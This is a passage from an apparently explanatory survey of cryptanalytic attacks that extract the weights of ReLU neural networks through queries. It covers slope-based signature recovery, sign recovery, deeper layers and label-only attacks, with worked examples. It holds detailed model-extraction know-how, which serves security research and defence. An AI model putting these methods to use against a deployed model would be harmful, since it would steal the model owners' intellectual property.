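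Jagielski and colleagues replaced most of these repetitions with a test that needs five queries. Suppose there is exactly one corner between $t_1$ and $t_2$. Two queries close together at each end give the output values $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the slopes $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the attacker extends the two end segments, they must meet at the corner, which is at

$$t^* = t_1 + \frac{y_2 - y_1 - (t_2 - t_1)\,m_2}{m_1 - m_2}.$$

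In the example, along the line $x_2 = 1$ from $x_1 = 0$ to $x_1 = 2$, the output is 1 at the left end, with slope 1, and 9 at the right end, with slope 7. The formula gives (9 − 1 − 14)/(1 − 7) = 1, so the corner should be at (1, 1), where extending the output linearly from either end gives 2. The fifth query, at (1, 1), does return 2. Jagielski and colleagues located corners to more than 20 bits of precision this way.

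The fifth query checks for a second corner. If the attacker starts at $x_1 = -2$ instead, the left end has value 0 and slope 0, and the two lines meet at $x_1 = 5/7$ with a predicted output of 0. The victim network returns about 1.71, so the range must contain more than one corner. The attacker splits the range at 0 and tests each half. The right half gives the corner at 1 again, and the left half gives one at −1, which belongs to the second neuron.

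This check can fail if several corners happen to be arranged so that the output still passes through the predicted point. Carlini and colleagues call such cases pathological and say they don't occur in practice.

Another problem arises when both ends have the same slope even though there are corners between them. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

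$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - \delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2a - \delta).$$

This function is zero everywhere except between *a* and *a + δ*, where it has a bump of height δ/2. Unless a query hits the bump, every slope the attacker measures is zero, so neither binary search nor the five-query test can locate it. Finding the bump takes at least about 1/δ queries.

Chen and colleagues proved that an attacker can learn any network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, the bounds on its weights and biases, and the precision required. The attacker gets a copy with a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, though its weights may differ from the victim's. The method divides a line through the input space into equal intervals and compares the network's gradients at the midpoints. The differences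 between these gradients include at least one representative of each cluster of similar neurons, and a linear regression combines them into the copy. Chen and colleagues also point out that no bounded number of queries can recover all the weights exactly if neurons may be arbitrarily similar. The attacks on trained networks avoid this problem by assuming that the neurons are distinct enough.

### Why every neuron but one cancels

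Write the network as

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k) + c,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron *k* and $a_k$ is its outgoing weight. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output, and an active one contributes $a_k(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$. Away from the boundaries, the gradient, which lists the slopes along all the inputs, is therefore

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} a_k w_k.$$

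Now take a critical point of neuron *j* and one input on each side of the boundary, both so close to it that no other neuron switches between them. Every other active neuron adds the same term to both gradients, and every inactive one adds nothing to either. When the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other, all of these terms cancel except neuron *j*'s:

$$\nabla f(x_{\text{active}}) - \nabla f(x_{\text{inactive}}) = a_j w_j.$$

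The attacker doesn't know which side is the active one, so the result is either $a_j w_j$ or its negative.

At (1, 1) in the example, the gradient on the right-hand side is 3·(2, −1) + (1, 1) = (7, −2). On the left, only the second neuron is active, so the gradient is (1, 1). The difference is (6, −3). The attacker cannot tell whether this is 3 times (2, −1) or 1 times (6, −3), but either choice leads to an equivalent copy. If the attacker chooses (2, −1), the bias *b* must satisfy 2 − 1 + *b* = 0, because the neuron's value at (1, 1) is zero, so *b* = −1. At the other critical point, (−1, 1), the gradients are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives weights (1, 1) and bias 0.

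An attacker who sees only outputs has to measure the change in slope with queries. Jagielski and colleagues did this by stepping a small distance ε from the critical point $x^*$ in both directions along one input $i$:

$$\frac{f(x^* + \varepsilon e_i) + f(x^* - \varepsilon e_i) - 2f(x^*)}{\varepsilon} = a_j\,|w_{j,i}|.$$

Here $e_i$ is a step of length 1 along input $i$. The other neurons' contributions cancel again, because their changes in the two directions are equal and opposite. In the example, steps along $x_1$ give outputs of 2 + 7ε and 2 − ε, so the result is 6. Steps along $x_2$ give 2 + ε and 2 + 2ε, so the result is 3.

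These results show that the first weight is twice as large as the second in magnitude, but not whether the two have the same sign. To find out, the attacker steps along both inputs at once. The outputs are then 2 + 5ε and 2 − 2ε, and the result is 3. It would have been 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs. The attacker then compares each remaining input with the first in the same way.

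If the victim returns several outputs, each one gives a separate measurement of the same signature. Suppose the example had a second output, and the first neuron contributed to it with weight −1. The slope changes at (1, 1) would be (6, −3) for the first output and (−2, 1) for the second, both multiples of (2, −1). *Beyond Scalar Probes* finds the single direction that best fits all these slope changes. This reduces the effect of measurement errors and requires no extra queries, because every query already returns all the outputs.

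### Which side is active

The weights (2, −1) with bias −1 describe the same boundary as (−2, 1) with bias 1. The first version is active on one side of it and the second on the other. If *z* stands for $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$, the two are related by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) + z.$$

They differ by *z* itself, which has no corner anywhere, so the attacker cannot tell them apart by measuring changes in slope.

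To determine each neuron's sign, the attacker finds a move that changes that neuron's value and leaves the others as they are. For the first neuron, the move *v* must satisfy $2v_1 - v_2 = 1$ and $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, which gives *v* = (1/3, −1/3). A step forward from (1, 1) to (4/3, 2/3) raises the output from 2 to 5, while a step back to (2/3, 4/3) leaves it at 2. The neuron is active on the forward side, so (2, −1) has the right sign. If the output had changed on the backward step instead, the attacker would reverse the signs of both weights and the bias. For the second neuron, the move is (1/3, 2/3). Starting from (−1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 on the forward step and stays at 0 on the backward step, so this sign is also right.

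Such a move exists for every neuron only if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. They can't be independent when there are more neurons than inputs. With a third neuron in the example, *v* would have to meet three conditions with only two coordinates. The networks that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had at least 100 more inputs than hidden neurons, and their weight vectors were always independent. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs and check which one makes the output layer's equations solvable. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so this soon becomes impractical.

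Milli and colleagues recovered the signs differently. They put both versions of every neuron, ReLU(*z*) and ReLU(−*z*), into one system of linear equations and solved for how much each contributes to the output. The wrong version of each neuron gets a coefficient of zero. Their method also needs independent weight vectors.

### Solving the output layer

Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of known quantities plus a bias. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the hidden neurons' values after the ReLU. The equation is

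$$f = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + c,$$

and three queries from the earlier phases are enough to solve it:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (4/3, 2/3) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The first row gives *c* = 0, the second $a_2$ = 1 and the third $a_1$ = 3, which completes the network. An attacker who had kept the signature as (6, −3), with bias −3, would have found $h_1$ = 3 in the last row and therefore $a_1$ = 1. This smaller value of $a_1$ offsets the larger incoming weights.

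With a real victim, the equations don't hold exactly because of rounding errors, so the attacker uses least squares to find the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Jagielski and colleagues reused the critical points from the first phase, so they needed no new queries to calculate the output layer.

### From gradients to outputs

Milli and colleagues studied services that explain their decisions. A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest saliency map is the gradient. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that an attacker who receives both gradients and outputs can, with high probability, recover a functionally equivalent copy. The proof covers networks with a single output, no biases and independent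 weight vectors.

In an appendix, they also showed that the attacker doesn't need the gradients and can instead estimate each one with finite differences, as data-free extraction does, by comparing the outputs of pairs of nearby queries. For most functions these estimates are only approximate, but for a ReLU network they are exact as long as the queried inputs all lie in the same linear region. The proof assumes that the victim's outputs contain no rounding error.

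In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the victim's gradients as well as its outputs, but did not try the calculation on trained networks. For a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

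Jagielski and colleagues made the calculation work on trained networks using outputs alone, and extended it to networks with biases and several outputs. The networks they attacked had between 16 and 512 hidden neurons and returned logits as 64-bit numbers. On the digit classifiers, the attack recovered the first weight matrix to an average of 23 bits of precision. The average error for one network was 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 on a network of similar size in an earlier attack by Batina and colleagues, which measured electromagnetic signals from the hardware. The subject of the images did not affect the results, because the attack depends only on the network and its size.

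### How rounding limits the result

Finite differences magnify rounding errors because the attacker divides by a very small step. Near (1, 1), the example's output is about 2, and a 64-bit number of that size has a rounding error of up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the attacker subtracts two such outputs and divides by a step of 10⁻⁶, the error in the slope can reach 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 32-bit numbers it can reach 0.24. With 16-bit numbers the two outputs will usually round to the same value, so the measured slope is zero. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers these attacks inapplicable to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which calculate with 16-bit numbers.

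A longer step reduces the rounding error but may cross a fold. From (0.9, 1), a step of 0.5 along $x_1$ gives a slope of 5.8, although the true slope is 1 to the left of the fold and 7 to the right. The best step is therefore the longest one that stays within a single linear region. *Beyond Scalar Probes* tries to find it by lengthening the step as far as possible. This can improve the estimate when the attacker can reliably detect whether a step has crossed a fold, but at low precision the attacker sometimes misses a crossing, and the estimate may get worse.

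This trade-off is also why Jagielski and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues step directly from the critical point and recover the relative signs separately. If they instead used the more obvious method of moving off the boundary first and then measuring the full gradient on each side, the second step would have to be much smaller than the first, or it might cross back over the boundary. Carlini and colleagues note that stepping directly allows a step orders of magnitude longer.

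Even with an average of 23 bits, a few errors can be large. Jagielski and colleagues found that about one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. One wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, because the attacker calculates the bias from the weights and the critical point. A wrong bias then affects the neuron's value on every input. Jagielski and colleagues largely compensated for these errors by keeping the hidden layer's calculated weights and using gradient descent to find a correction to its biases and new weights for the output layer.

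Carlini and colleagues instead made the calculation more precise. Their first estimate of a neuron's weights is accurate to about 20 bits. From it they compute many other inputs at which the neuron's value should be zero, and near each one they run a short search for the true critical point. These points all lie on one flat boundary, so they can solve for the weights from the points' positions without measuring slopes. Because the points can be far apart, small errors in their positions barely change the calculated tilt of the boundary.

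Some of these searches find a different neuron's boundary by mistake. Carlini and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the searches so short that about half find nothing, and they fit the weights with a method that tolerates outliers. If the fit still fails, they keep the first estimate. The refinement typically reduced the relative error in the weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or less. On a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, the largest weight error was less than one billionth, compared with about 0.3 for the attack by Jagielski and colleagues.

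## Calculating the weights of deeper networks

With one hidden layer, every critical point belongs to that layer, and the attacker can change each of the layer's inputs separately. With two hidden layers, a search along a line finds critical points from both layers but doesn't reveal which layer each point belongs to. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so the attacker can change them only through the first layer, and about half of them are zero at any given point. Errors in the first layer's weights also carry over into everything the attacker calculates later. Carlini and colleagues dealt with each of these problems, but in most networks their method of sign recovery is practical only for narrow layers.

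One extra neuron in the earlier example is enough to show what changes. Call its two hidden neurons P and Q, so that P = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and Q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). A neuron R in a second hidden layer takes their outputs and computes

$$R = \mathrm{ReLU}(P + 2Q - 4).$$

Its outgoing weight is 1.

### Telling the layers apart

P switches between active and inactive along the straight line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, and the slope changes by some multiple of (2, −1) at every critical point the attacker finds there. R's boundary bends because R's inputs depend on whether P and Q are active. At (1.5, −1), both are active, R's value before the ReLU is 4x₁ + x₂ − 5, and the slope changes by (4, 1). At (0, 2), only Q is active, R's value before the ReLU is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4, and the slope changes by (2, 2).

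To separate first-layer critical points from deeper ones, Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer recovery at every point they have found and look for repeated signatures. A first-layer neuron gives the same signature at each of its critical points, while the results for a deeper neuron vary from point to point. The attacker needs at least two critical points for each first-layer neuron, so the random search has to find many more points than there are neurons.

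Once the attacker has the first layer, including its signs, they can calculate its outputs for any input. They then repeat the procedure on the rest of the network, which has one fewer hidden layer. The solved layers also reduce the number of queries needed, because the attacker can calculate where a search line crosses their boundaries and search only between those points.

### Merging partial signatures

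In a deeper layer, the attacker usually can't change one hidden value without changing the others. Carlini and colleagues instead step away from the critical point in many random directions and use the layers they have already recovered to calculate how each step changes the hidden values. Each direction gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights.

For R, two directions are enough. At (1.5, −1), a step along x₁ raises P by 2 and Q by 1 per unit of distance, and a step along x₂ lowers P by 1 and raises Q by 1. If R's weights are *u* and *v*, the slope change of (4, 1) means that

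$$2u + v = 4, \qquad -u + v = 1,$$

so *u* = 1 and *v* = 2. P is 3 and Q is 0.5 at this point, and R's value before the ReLU must be zero, which gives a bias of −4. As in the first layer, the attacker knows these numbers only up to a common factor, whose sign is still open.

At (0, 2), the same method gives the attacker *v* but not *u*. P is inactive there, so small steps don't change its output, and both equations reduce to *v* = 2. In general, each critical point gives a partial signature that covers only the weights from neurons active at that point. A point where the whole previous layer is active would give the full signature, but such a point may not exist.

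Carlini and colleagues therefore merge partial signatures from several critical points of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights, and two critical points give these results:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one critical point | 2 | 4 | −2 | unknown |
| From another | unknown | −6 | 3 | −9 |
| The second result times −2/3 | unknown | 4 | −2 | 6 |
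| Merged | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

In both results, weight 2 is −2 times weight 3. This suggests that the two points belong to the same neuron, and multiplying the second result by −2/3 puts them on the same scale. If the ratios had differed, the points would have belonged to different neurons. This test requires the results to share at least two weights, because scaling can always make two single numbers match.

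Measurements contain errors, so the ratios never match exactly. Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures if enough of their entries agree to within about 10⁻⁵, and treat each linked group as one neuron. To find the scale factor between two results, they take the median ratio over all shared weights, so one bad measurement has little effect. They also avoid scaling everything by a single fixed weight, because if that weight were tiny, its large relative error would spread to all the others.

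### Keeping errors from growing

The attacker calculates hidden values from the recovered weights, so an error in one layer introduces errors into the equations for the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third layer unrecoverable.

The attacker avoids this by refining each layer, as in the one-layer attack, before moving on to the next. In a deeper layer, they pass the corrected critical points through the solved layers and fit each neuron's weights to the resulting hidden values. The refinement roughly doubles the number of correct bits, up to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

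With refinement, Carlini and colleagues recovered networks with up to three hidden layers. Their copy of an 80-40-20-1 network with 4,020 parameters had a worst-case output error below 10⁻¹². They also recovered a 10-20-20-1 network that an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding had failed to recover in ten attempts.

### Why signs became the bottleneck

The one-layer method of sign recovery, which changes one neuron's value while holding the others fixed, works in a deeper layer only if the attacker has enough control over the layer's inputs. Inactive neurons in earlier layers block many of these changes, and a ReLU never outputs a negative value. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that for the method to work, each layer would have to be about half as wide as the one before, which is rare in practice.

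For other networks, Carlini and colleagues again try every combination of signs. They can't check a combination against the output layer while later hidden layers are unknown, so they collect critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. That neuron's value is zero at all of these points, so with the right signs, the hidden values there must all satisfy the same linear equation.

R has critical points at (1.5, −1), (0, 2) and (1, −3). An attacker who knows the signatures of P and Q can calculate their outputs there for all four combinations of signs:

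| Signs tried | (P, Q) at (1.5, −1) | (P, Q) at (0, 2) | (P, Q) at (1, −3) | On one line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (3, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | Yes |
| P reversed | (0, 0.5) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | No |
| Q reversed | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | No |
| Both reversed | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | No |

In the first row, all three pairs satisfy P + 2Q = 4. No other combination puts the three pairs on a line, so this determines both signs.

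To collect the points, the attacker starts at one critical point and follows the neuron's boundary. The boundary stays flat until it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, where it bends. The attacker can calculate where they meet even if the earlier neuron's sign is still unknown, because a neuron has the same boundary with either sign. A few queries around the bend show where the boundary continues. The attacker keeps following it until the collected points include some on both sides of every neuron's boundary in the layer.

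The number of queries grows only in proportion to the layer's width, but *n* neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of signs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives times for this search on the second layer of small networks. The search took a little over three minutes with 20 neurons, and the paper's figures are about 36 hours for 25 neurons and about two months for 30. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ combinations, so no computer could finish the search.

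### Three faster ways to find signs

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Which method works for a given layer depends mainly on how many independent directions the attacker can move that layer's inputs in. Their main test network had 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. At random inputs, an average of 127 independent directions survived the first hidden layer, 80 the second and 71 the third. The number then settled at 68 instead of continuing to halve, because each layer's weights mix the surviving directions, so most of them reach an active neuron.

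The system-of-equations method suits layers where the attacker still has at least as many independent directions as there are neurons. Around a fixed input, a small step changes the output by

$$c_1 y_1 + c_2 y_2 + \dots + c_n y_n,$$

where $y_k$ is the change in neuron *k*'s value before the ReLU and $c_k$ is that neuron's effect on the output. An inactive neuron has no effect, so its $c_k$ is zero. The attacker can calculate every $y_k$ from the signatures, up to sign, and measure the change in the output. With *n* independent steps they can solve for all the effects and see which neurons are inactive.

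The original example, with output 3P + Q, shows how this settles the signs. Suppose the attacker has the right sign for P but has written Q's weights as (−1, −1). At the input (0, 2), the output's slope is (1, 1), which gives the equations 2c₁ − c₂ = 1 and −c₁ − c₂ = 1. These give c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −1, so P is inactive and Q is active. The attacker's version of P is −3 at this input, which fits an inactive neuron. Their version of Q is −2 even though Q is active, so they must have the wrong sign for Q.

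This takes only *n* + 1 queries for a layer of *n* neurons. It normally works for the first two hidden layers of a network that doesn't widen, because the attacker can find an input at which the whole first layer is active. It usually fails for later layers because too few directions remain.

The neuron wiggle can work with fewer available directions. From a critical point of one neuron, the attacker takes two small steps in opposite directions, chosen to change the neuron's value as much as possible. The best direction within the layer is parallel to the neuron's weights, or as close to that as the available directions allow. One step activates the neuron and lets its change through to the output, while the ReLU blocks the change on the other step. The attacker assumes that the step with the larger effect on the output is the one that activated the neuron.

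Other neurons also change a little, which can make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose the chosen neuron adds 5 to the output on the activating step, and the others add 2. The output changes by 7 on this step and by −2 on the opposite one, so the attacker correctly picks the side with the larger change. If the others add −2 instead, the changes have sizes 3 and 2 and the answer is still right, but if they add −4, the sizes are 1 and 4 and the answer is wrong. The test fails only if the other neurons' total contribution has the opposite sign to the chosen neuron's and is more than half its size.

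Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 200 critical points of the same neuron and take a majority vote. Different neurons in the later layers are active at each point, so the contributions vary and the errors tend to be outvoted. They roughly estimate that, in random networks, having *d* directions in a layer of *n* neurons multiplies the chosen neuron's change by √(d/n), while the disturbance from the others stays about the same. With 68 directions and 256 neurons, about half of the original change remains, which is still enough for a majority to emerge.

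In the last hidden layer, a vote is less reliable. Each neuron's effect on the output is now a fixed outgoing weight, so a neuron with a small weight can lose at nearly every point. The last-layer method makes use of these fixed weights. The attacker first calculates each outgoing weight $c_k$ from the change in slope at a critical point, which is the same for either sign. If $e_k$ is the neuron's value before the ReLU under a guessed sign, the output is

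$$f(x) = \sum_k c_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-e_k) + s_k e_k\big) + b.$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula follows from the earlier identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. The attacker knows everything in the formula except the $s_k$ and the bias *b*, so *n* + 1 suitable inputs are enough to determine all the signs at once.

### The test on CIFAR-10

The main model attacked in the tests was a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten outputs and 1,249,802 parameters. It labelled 52.5% of test images correctly, which is about normal for a network with only fully connected ReLU layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the system of equations for hidden layers 1 and 2, the neuron wiggle for layers 3 to 7, and the last-layer method for layer 8.

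The system of equations took about 16 seconds per layer and the last-layer method about three minutes. The wiggle took about four minutes per neuron, but a computer can work on all the neurons in a layer at once. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimated from the time per neuron that a machine with 256 cores would find all the signs in about half an hour, but they did not time such a run.

The system of equations and the last-layer method got every sign right. The wiggle got every sign right in layers 3 to 6 but three of the 256 wrong in layer 7, all by narrow majorities, such as 105 votes to 95. The wiggle also worked on a network that widened from 100 inputs to hidden layers of 200 neurons, where the system of equations can't be used.

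However, the experiment covered only sign recovery. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's signature, so the result does not show that anyone could extract a network of this size from its outputs.

### Running the whole attack

Foerster and colleagues combined Carlini and colleagues' signature recovery with the neuron wiggle in one program and timed both. In the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network, recovering the signatures took 207 seconds and the wiggle took 20, so signature recovery was the bottleneck. The original wiggle program had needed 845 seconds to do the wiggle because it used a slower software library to run the victim network.

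They then cut the wiggle's running time to less than two seconds by using 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200. Extra points rarely helped. Foerster and colleagues found that some neurons' signs stayed uncertain however many points they tried, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected more points to correct the remaining wrong signs. These neurons have weights close to those of others in the layer, so a wiggle that moves one also moves its neighbours. When the researchers artificially moved such a neuron away from its neighbours, the wiggle found the right sign with high confidence, but when they moved it closer, it gave the wrong sign, also with high confidence.

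Foerster and colleagues propose trying both signs for these low-confidence neurons and attempting to recover the next layer with each combination. Five uncertain neurons would require 32 attempts, and only the right combination should finish without errors. They did not build this parallel search, and their program assumed that earlier layers were correct. In 4 of 13 test networks, one wrong sign fell outside the low-confidence group, so the search might have missed it on the first pass.

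A single wrong sign can ruin the attack because signature recovery then fails in the next layer. Wrong signs also make the copy match the original less closely. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing one hard-to-find sign in the second layer reduced agreement with the original to 94.5%, and reversing five reduced it to between 55% and 68%.

The largest network that Foerster and colleagues report recovering completely is an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters. (They give its shape as 784-64-64-1, which would have 54,465 parameters, so either the shape or the parameter count must be wrong.) Recovery took 98 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for the earlier methods combined. The first hidden layer took about 90 minutes, the second about eight, and the output layer less than a millisecond.

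This 98-minute total is a best case. Foerster and colleagues attacked each layer separately, assuming that the earlier layers had been recovered correctly, and added up the times. They also left out precision refinement, which would have taken several times longer than the rest of the attack. They argue that an attacker can often skip this step because the recovered weights were already accurate to about 10⁻⁸. When it is needed, they say, the attacker can refine one layer while starting on the next.

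Depth remained a much greater obstacle. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, the attack recovered the second layer's signatures in about eight minutes. After 36 hours, it had recovered six of the 16 signatures in layer 4 and none in layer 8.

Networks trained on real data are also harder to attack than the networks trained on random data that Carlini and colleagues used for their tests on deeper networks. To complete a signature, the attacker needs critical points that together activate every neuron in the previous layer, and many neurons in a network trained on real data are rarely active. Recovering the second-layer signatures of a 784-64-64-1 network trained on random data took 135 seconds. For two networks of the same shape trained on MNIST, it took 496 and 4,650 seconds, although the two differed only in the random seed for training.

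The attack's own random choices also affect its running time and accuracy. On the second layer of one network with three hidden layers, one run finished in 54 seconds with every neuron correct. Three other runs took over 1,000 seconds each and got four, five and ten of the 16 neurons wrong.

### When one point gives too few equations

A partial signature can also fail to determine the weights it covers. If 100 neurons in the previous layer are active but the attacker can move them in only 68 independent directions, there are too few equations to solve for the 100 weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* calls this more severe than missing weights, because it can prevent the attacker from recovering a neuron's signature at all. The paper describes a solution by Liu and colleagues, who worked on recovering signatures in deeper networks than earlier attacks had reached.

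Their method combines equations from different critical points of the same neuron. Suppose three neurons in the previous layer are active, but the attacker has only two independent directions. The possible signatures form a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. A critical point elsewhere on the neuron's boundary usually gives a different plane. The true signature must lie on the line where the two planes meet, which determines the weights up to a common factor.

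The attacker also has to know that both points belong to the same neuron. With three weights, the intersection can't confirm this, because any two planes through the origin meet in at least a line. With more weights and enough equations, the sets of possible signatures for points on different neurons should overlap only at zero. If the two points' sets share a direction, the points very probably belong to the same neuron, and that direction is its signature.

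### Using all the outputs

Carlini and colleagues' attack tracks only one of the victim model's outputs. If the slope of that output barely changes when a neuron switches, the attacker may miss the critical point, even if the slopes of the other outputs change clearly. The method in *Beyond Scalar Probes* combines all the outputs, which also contain information about a neuron's outgoing weights.

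In the earlier two-output example, the slope changes for one neuron were (6, −3) and (−2, 1). Written as a table of numbers, they form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is a multiple of the incoming weights (2, −1), and each column is a multiple of the outgoing weights (3, −1). For a neuron in the last hidden layer of a deep network, the columns also give its weights to the output layer, up to a common factor, even if the attacker hasn't solved the earlier layers.

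The columns alone leave biases and signs unresolved, so they aren't enough to work backwards from the output and meet the forward attack in the middle. *Beyond Scalar Probes* concludes that they don't directly strengthen a complete attack. The practical benefit is the gain in precision, which was clearest when the victim calculated with 32-bit numbers.

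## Calculating weights when only the predicted label is returned

The calculations so far all need logits, because the attacker finds each neuron through a change in the output's slope. If the owner returns only labels, the attacker can't measure that slope, because a small change in the input almost never changes the label. The attacker can still locate the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches between active and inactive.

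The two-neuron example becomes a label-only victim if it answers "yes" when 3P + Q is greater than 2 and "no" otherwise, with P = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and Q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). P switches at (2, 3), but the output there is 5, so every nearby answer is "yes" and the attacker notices nothing. The decision boundary has three straight pieces. The last column gives each piece's normal, the direction at right angles to it:

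| Active neurons | Piece of the boundary | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Q | x₁ + x₂ = 2 | (1, 1) |
| P and Q | 7x₁ − 2x₂ = 5 | (7, −2) |
| P | 6x₁ − 3x₂ = 5 | (6, −3) |

The first two pieces meet at (1, 1), where P switches, and the last two meet at (5/9, −5/9), where Q switches. Both are intersection points, which are inputs that lie on both the decision boundary and a neuron's switching boundary.

### Finding an intersection point

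*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2025) showed how to find such points, which it calls dual points. The attacker first runs a binary search between two random inputs with different labels to find a point on the decision boundary. The attacker then takes a small step sideways and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby. The line through the two points follows the boundary until the boundary bends.

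In the example, an attacker who has found (0, 2) and (0.1, 1.9) moves along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The labels just to either side of the line differ up to (1, 1). At (1.1, 0.9), the output is 2.9 and the label is "yes" on both sides, so the boundary must bend before this point.

The attacker then measures the normal on each side of the bend. From a boundary point, they take a small step along one input and search along another until they return to the boundary. From (0.5, 1.5), a step of 0.02 along x₁ requires a step of −0.02 along x₂, so the normal has direction (1, 1). From (0.8, 0.3), on the other side of the bend, the same step requires 0.07 along x₂, so the normal has direction (7, −2). For a network with 784 inputs, the attacker needs 783 of these searches for each normal, and every intersection point has two normals. These searches use most of the queries in a label-only attack.

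### From bends to signatures

The search gives the direction of each normal but not its length, so the attacker cannot simply subtract one normal from the other to get P's signature, as they could with logits. One intersection point shows only that the signature is some combination of the two normals. A second intersection point on the same neuron's boundary is usually enough to determine which combination.

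Three inputs are enough to see how. The decision boundary is then a surface that bends along a crease. The crease is a straight line at right angles to both normals, and it lies within the neuron's own flat boundary. Suppose the attacker finds these two intersection points:

| Intersection point | Normals on the two sides | Direction of the crease |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) | (1, −1, −3) |
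| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |

Many planes contain the first crease, but only one contains both. The signature is the direction perpendicular to both creases, (2, −1, 1). The neuron's value must be zero at either point, so its bias is −1.

The attacker also has to check that both points belong to the same neuron. If they do, the step from one point to the other lies in the same plane as the creases, as (−1, 0, 2) does here. A step between points on two different neurons would almost certainly point out of the plane. With more inputs, the attacker makes the same check by counting how many independent directions the two creases span together.

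A deeper neuron's boundary is flat only in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The attacker therefore passes each intersection point and its crease through the layers already solved and compares the creases in that space. The comparison leaves out neurons that are inactive at both points, because they contribute only zeros. As in attacks that use logits, the attacker may need many points to complete a signature.

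Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found that numerical errors make two unrelated points appear to match with a probability of around one in a million. They therefore look for groups in which every point matches every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of points, so 400,000 points require about 80 billion comparisons.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algebraic method to speed up this grouping. Its black-box tests, which use only the victim's answers, cover a fully connected network and a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For a larger fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the paper only estimates the running time, by counting comparisons with access to the network's internals and multiplying that count by the average time per comparison on a subset of the points.

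### Signs by walking along the boundary

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only cryptanalytic attack on ReLU networks. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, the attack needed only polynomially many queries, but its running time grew exponentially because it tried every combination of signs. It worked only for two-class networks, and its signature recovery was efficient only for certain architectures. The tests covered at most four hidden neurons in two layers.

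To avoid trying every combination, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues adapted the neuron wiggle to labels. The wiggle compares how much the output changes on the two sides of a neuron's boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure that change, so they start at an intersection point and walk along the decision boundary in both directions, at right angles to the crease, until the next bend. On the active side, the neuron passes its change on to later layers, so a later neuron tends to switch sooner, and the side with the shorter walk is probably the active one.

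Some of these bends come from neurons in earlier layers and carry no information about the sign. The attacker has already solved those layers, so it can recognise these bends and leave them out of the comparison. As with the wiggle, a single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker takes a vote over many intersection points of the same neuron. About 100 points were enough in the first layer, and deeper layers needed about 1,000.

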